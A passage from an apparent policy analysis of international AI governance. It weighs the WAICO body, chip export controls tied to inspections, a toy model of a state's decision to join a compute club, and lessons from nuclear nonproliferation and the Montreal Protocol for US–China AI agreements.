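China's government condemns American controls but has built a similar system for rare earths, so it evidently does not object to controls in principle. Among membership-based bodies, it prefers those it can shape. Guey and colleagues read WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, as a case of "competitive regime creation", in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build rival ones. President Xi also calls for safeguards in public, as he did at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Calling for safeguards in general is easier for Xi than opening Chinese data centres to foreign inspectors, which WAICO does not require.

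For middle powers, the main attractions of membership are access and a say in the rules. Twelve of WAICO's first signatories were Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. At the same event, UN Secretary-General Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua reports. Since the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading models, most middle powers have little to bargain with individually. Joining several undemanding bodies requires little of them and keeps them on good terms with both suppliers, whereas a stricter body might force them to choose between the two.

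States may also reject a club because others wrote its rules. India, which tested its first nuclear device too late to count as a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has always called the treaty discriminatory and has never joined. Even the states that joined were later faced with a condition they had not negotiated, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to require full inspections. A government invited to join an AI agency could reasonably ask who could add conditions after it signs.

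Voting rules can reduce this fear. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and its members elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind. An AI agency could similarly reserve seats for the chip-producing states without giving them a majority.

### A state deciding whether to join

An invented example shows how these considerations interact. A country can join a club that supplies advanced chips and models to members that follow its safety rules. Access is worth 10 to the country, following the rules costs 3, and staying out is worth 4. There is a probability *p* that the club's suppliers withdraw access even though the country has kept the rules. Joining pays only if

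10(1 − *p*) − 3 > 4

so *p* must be below 0.3. If Chinese chips and open-weight models improve enough to make staying out worth 6, *p* must be below 0.1. A country that puts the risk at 0.2 would therefore join in the first case and refuse in the second, although the club's offer has not changed.

The club can respond by paying part of the country's costs. If this reduces them from 3 to 1, the country will again accept any risk below 0.3. Members can also refuse to sell chips to outsiders. If that lowers the value of staying out from 4 to 2, the country should join as long as *p* is below 0.5. But if the threat convinces the country that suppliers use access as a weapon, and its estimate of *p* rises to 0.6, joining is worth only 1 and the country stays out.

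The June 2026 shutdown is evidence that *p* is above zero, because allies lost access to an American model without having broken any rule. It is only weak evidence of how large *p* is. Users regained access in less than three weeks, about 5 per cent of a year. But a government may worry mostly about losing access during a war, when a three-week interruption could do far more harm.

The example leaves out much of what a real government would consider. It treats access as all or nothing and the choice as final, whereas countries can lose access temporarily, leave later, or join while building a substitute, as Europe did when it used GPS while building Galileo. It also leaves out other countries' decisions. A club becomes more valuable as more suppliers join, and it may make the world safer for everyone, including countries that stay out, which gives each country a reason to leave the burden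 to others. Ministries may also disagree about the numbers, since a defence ministry usually fears dependence more than a trade ministry does.

### Ways to combine them

**Export controls can be the penalty for staying outside an agreement.** The clearest AI proposal of this kind is Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would deny large numbers of advanced chips to states outside an inspection system. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports for states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which members share one list of the countries that may receive chips, or of those that may not, so that an export in effect needs a licence from an international authority. The paper warns that such an agreement would be hard to protect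 against a member that later breaks it, because a supplier that left could start selling to anyone and a buyer that left would keep the chips it had.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes combining export controls and limits on chip production with a global chip registry and hardware that caps the size of a training run. The paper compares this system to tax collection, where employers withhold most of the money in advance and auditors look for the rest afterwards. The system would be harder to evade than export controls alone, but it depends on some hardware that does not exist yet.

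The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, suggests that a penalty works better alongside a benefit. It banned members from trading those chemicals with non-members. China and India still stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and that the alternatives were expensive. They joined after members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. The trade ban made staying out less attractive, and the fund made compliance cheaper.

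**Licences can depend on safeguards.** BIS can already attach conditions to a licence without a treaty. Its current conditions mostly concern who gets the chips. For example, the H200 rule requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers but does not require safety tests for the models they train. BIS could add such tests, or offer chips with slow connections to buyers who refuse them. Belfield suggests that suppliers could sell such chips to countries that cannot buy the ordinary version, because the slow connections make them hard to combine into a large training cluster. The risk is that buyers could still train good models on them, as Chinese developers did on Nvidia's A800 and H800 despite their slower connections.

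Supervised options, such as the subsidised access to monitored cloud services that Gomes considers, could also draw some buyers away from smugglers. The main weakness of conditional licences is that one government can change the conditions, so they do little to lower *p*. BIS could reduce the risk of such changes by guaranteeing a licence for several years to any buyer that kept passing inspections.

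**A government can lift controls in exchange for verified limits.** The United States might, for example, allow sales of high-bandwidth memory if China let inspectors monitor its largest data centres. Each side would want protection in case the other took the benefit and then broke the deal. The United States can restore a control but cannot recover memory it has already shipped, so it could deliver in small batches after each inspection, or rent out computing power and cut off the customer if inspections stopped. China would probably demand inspections of American data centres too. That would require limits on American companies, which the Trump administration has avoided.

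### Do controls bring an agreement closer?

Supporters of the leverage argument think China will accept limits on AI only if it has something to gain from them. Belfield writes that strengthening the controls now preserves the option of using chip access to support an agreement later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends preparations for an agreement, including tracking AI chips and keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries. It also advises governments to avoid steps that would make an agreement harder, such as building secret data centres. Opponents reply that the controls themselves make an agreement harder, because they convince Beijing that Washington wants to hold China back permanently.

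Iran is the best-known case in which economic pressure came before a deal on a dangerous technology. An opposition group revealed its secret nuclear work in 2002, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The deal supports the leverage argument, but Iran kept adding centrifuges for enriching uranium while under pressure, from about 3,000 in late 2007 to about 19,000 in 2013, so the negotiators had a much larger programme to limit.

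The deal also shows how a government can waste its leverage. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. A Chinese negotiator could conclude that accepting inspectors does not guarantee lasting relief.

Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, after more than a decade of sanctions and the interception of centrifuge parts bound for the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year. But in 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

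India outlasted its suppliers' restrictions on nuclear trade. The restrictions began after its 1974 nuclear test, but India developed weapons anyway and tested them in 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed trade to resume after India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. India gained fuel and technology without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its weapons. China resembles India more than Libya because it has a large economy, a capable industry and time to develop substitutes.

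These cases are weak evidence of how often pressure works, because each of them ended in a deal. North Korea has faced UN sanctions since 2006 and has expanded its arsenal. Iran, Libya and India could each get relief by meeting an identifiable condition, either accepting inspections or dismantling a programme. China has had no comparable offer on AI. The United States has instead traded chip access for magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue.

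Recent diplomacy counts against the strongest version of the mistrust argument. In November 2024, two years after the main chip controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. When the two governments agreed to the AI incident channel in September 2026, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Bessent said they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

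*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. A promise to keep a human involved is also easy to make and hard for a rival to check. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, the subjects where the controls matter most. The controls have therefore not stopped the two governments from making promises, but neither has yet had to trust the other with anything valuable.

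US leverage depends on which product the United States withholds. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, so permission to buy that chip is unlikely to persuade Beijing to accept inspectors. High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines would be a more tempting offer, because China cannot yet make enough of the memory or build its own EUV machines. But China would also need them to make its own chips, so by trading them for an agreement the United States would give up much of its future leverage.
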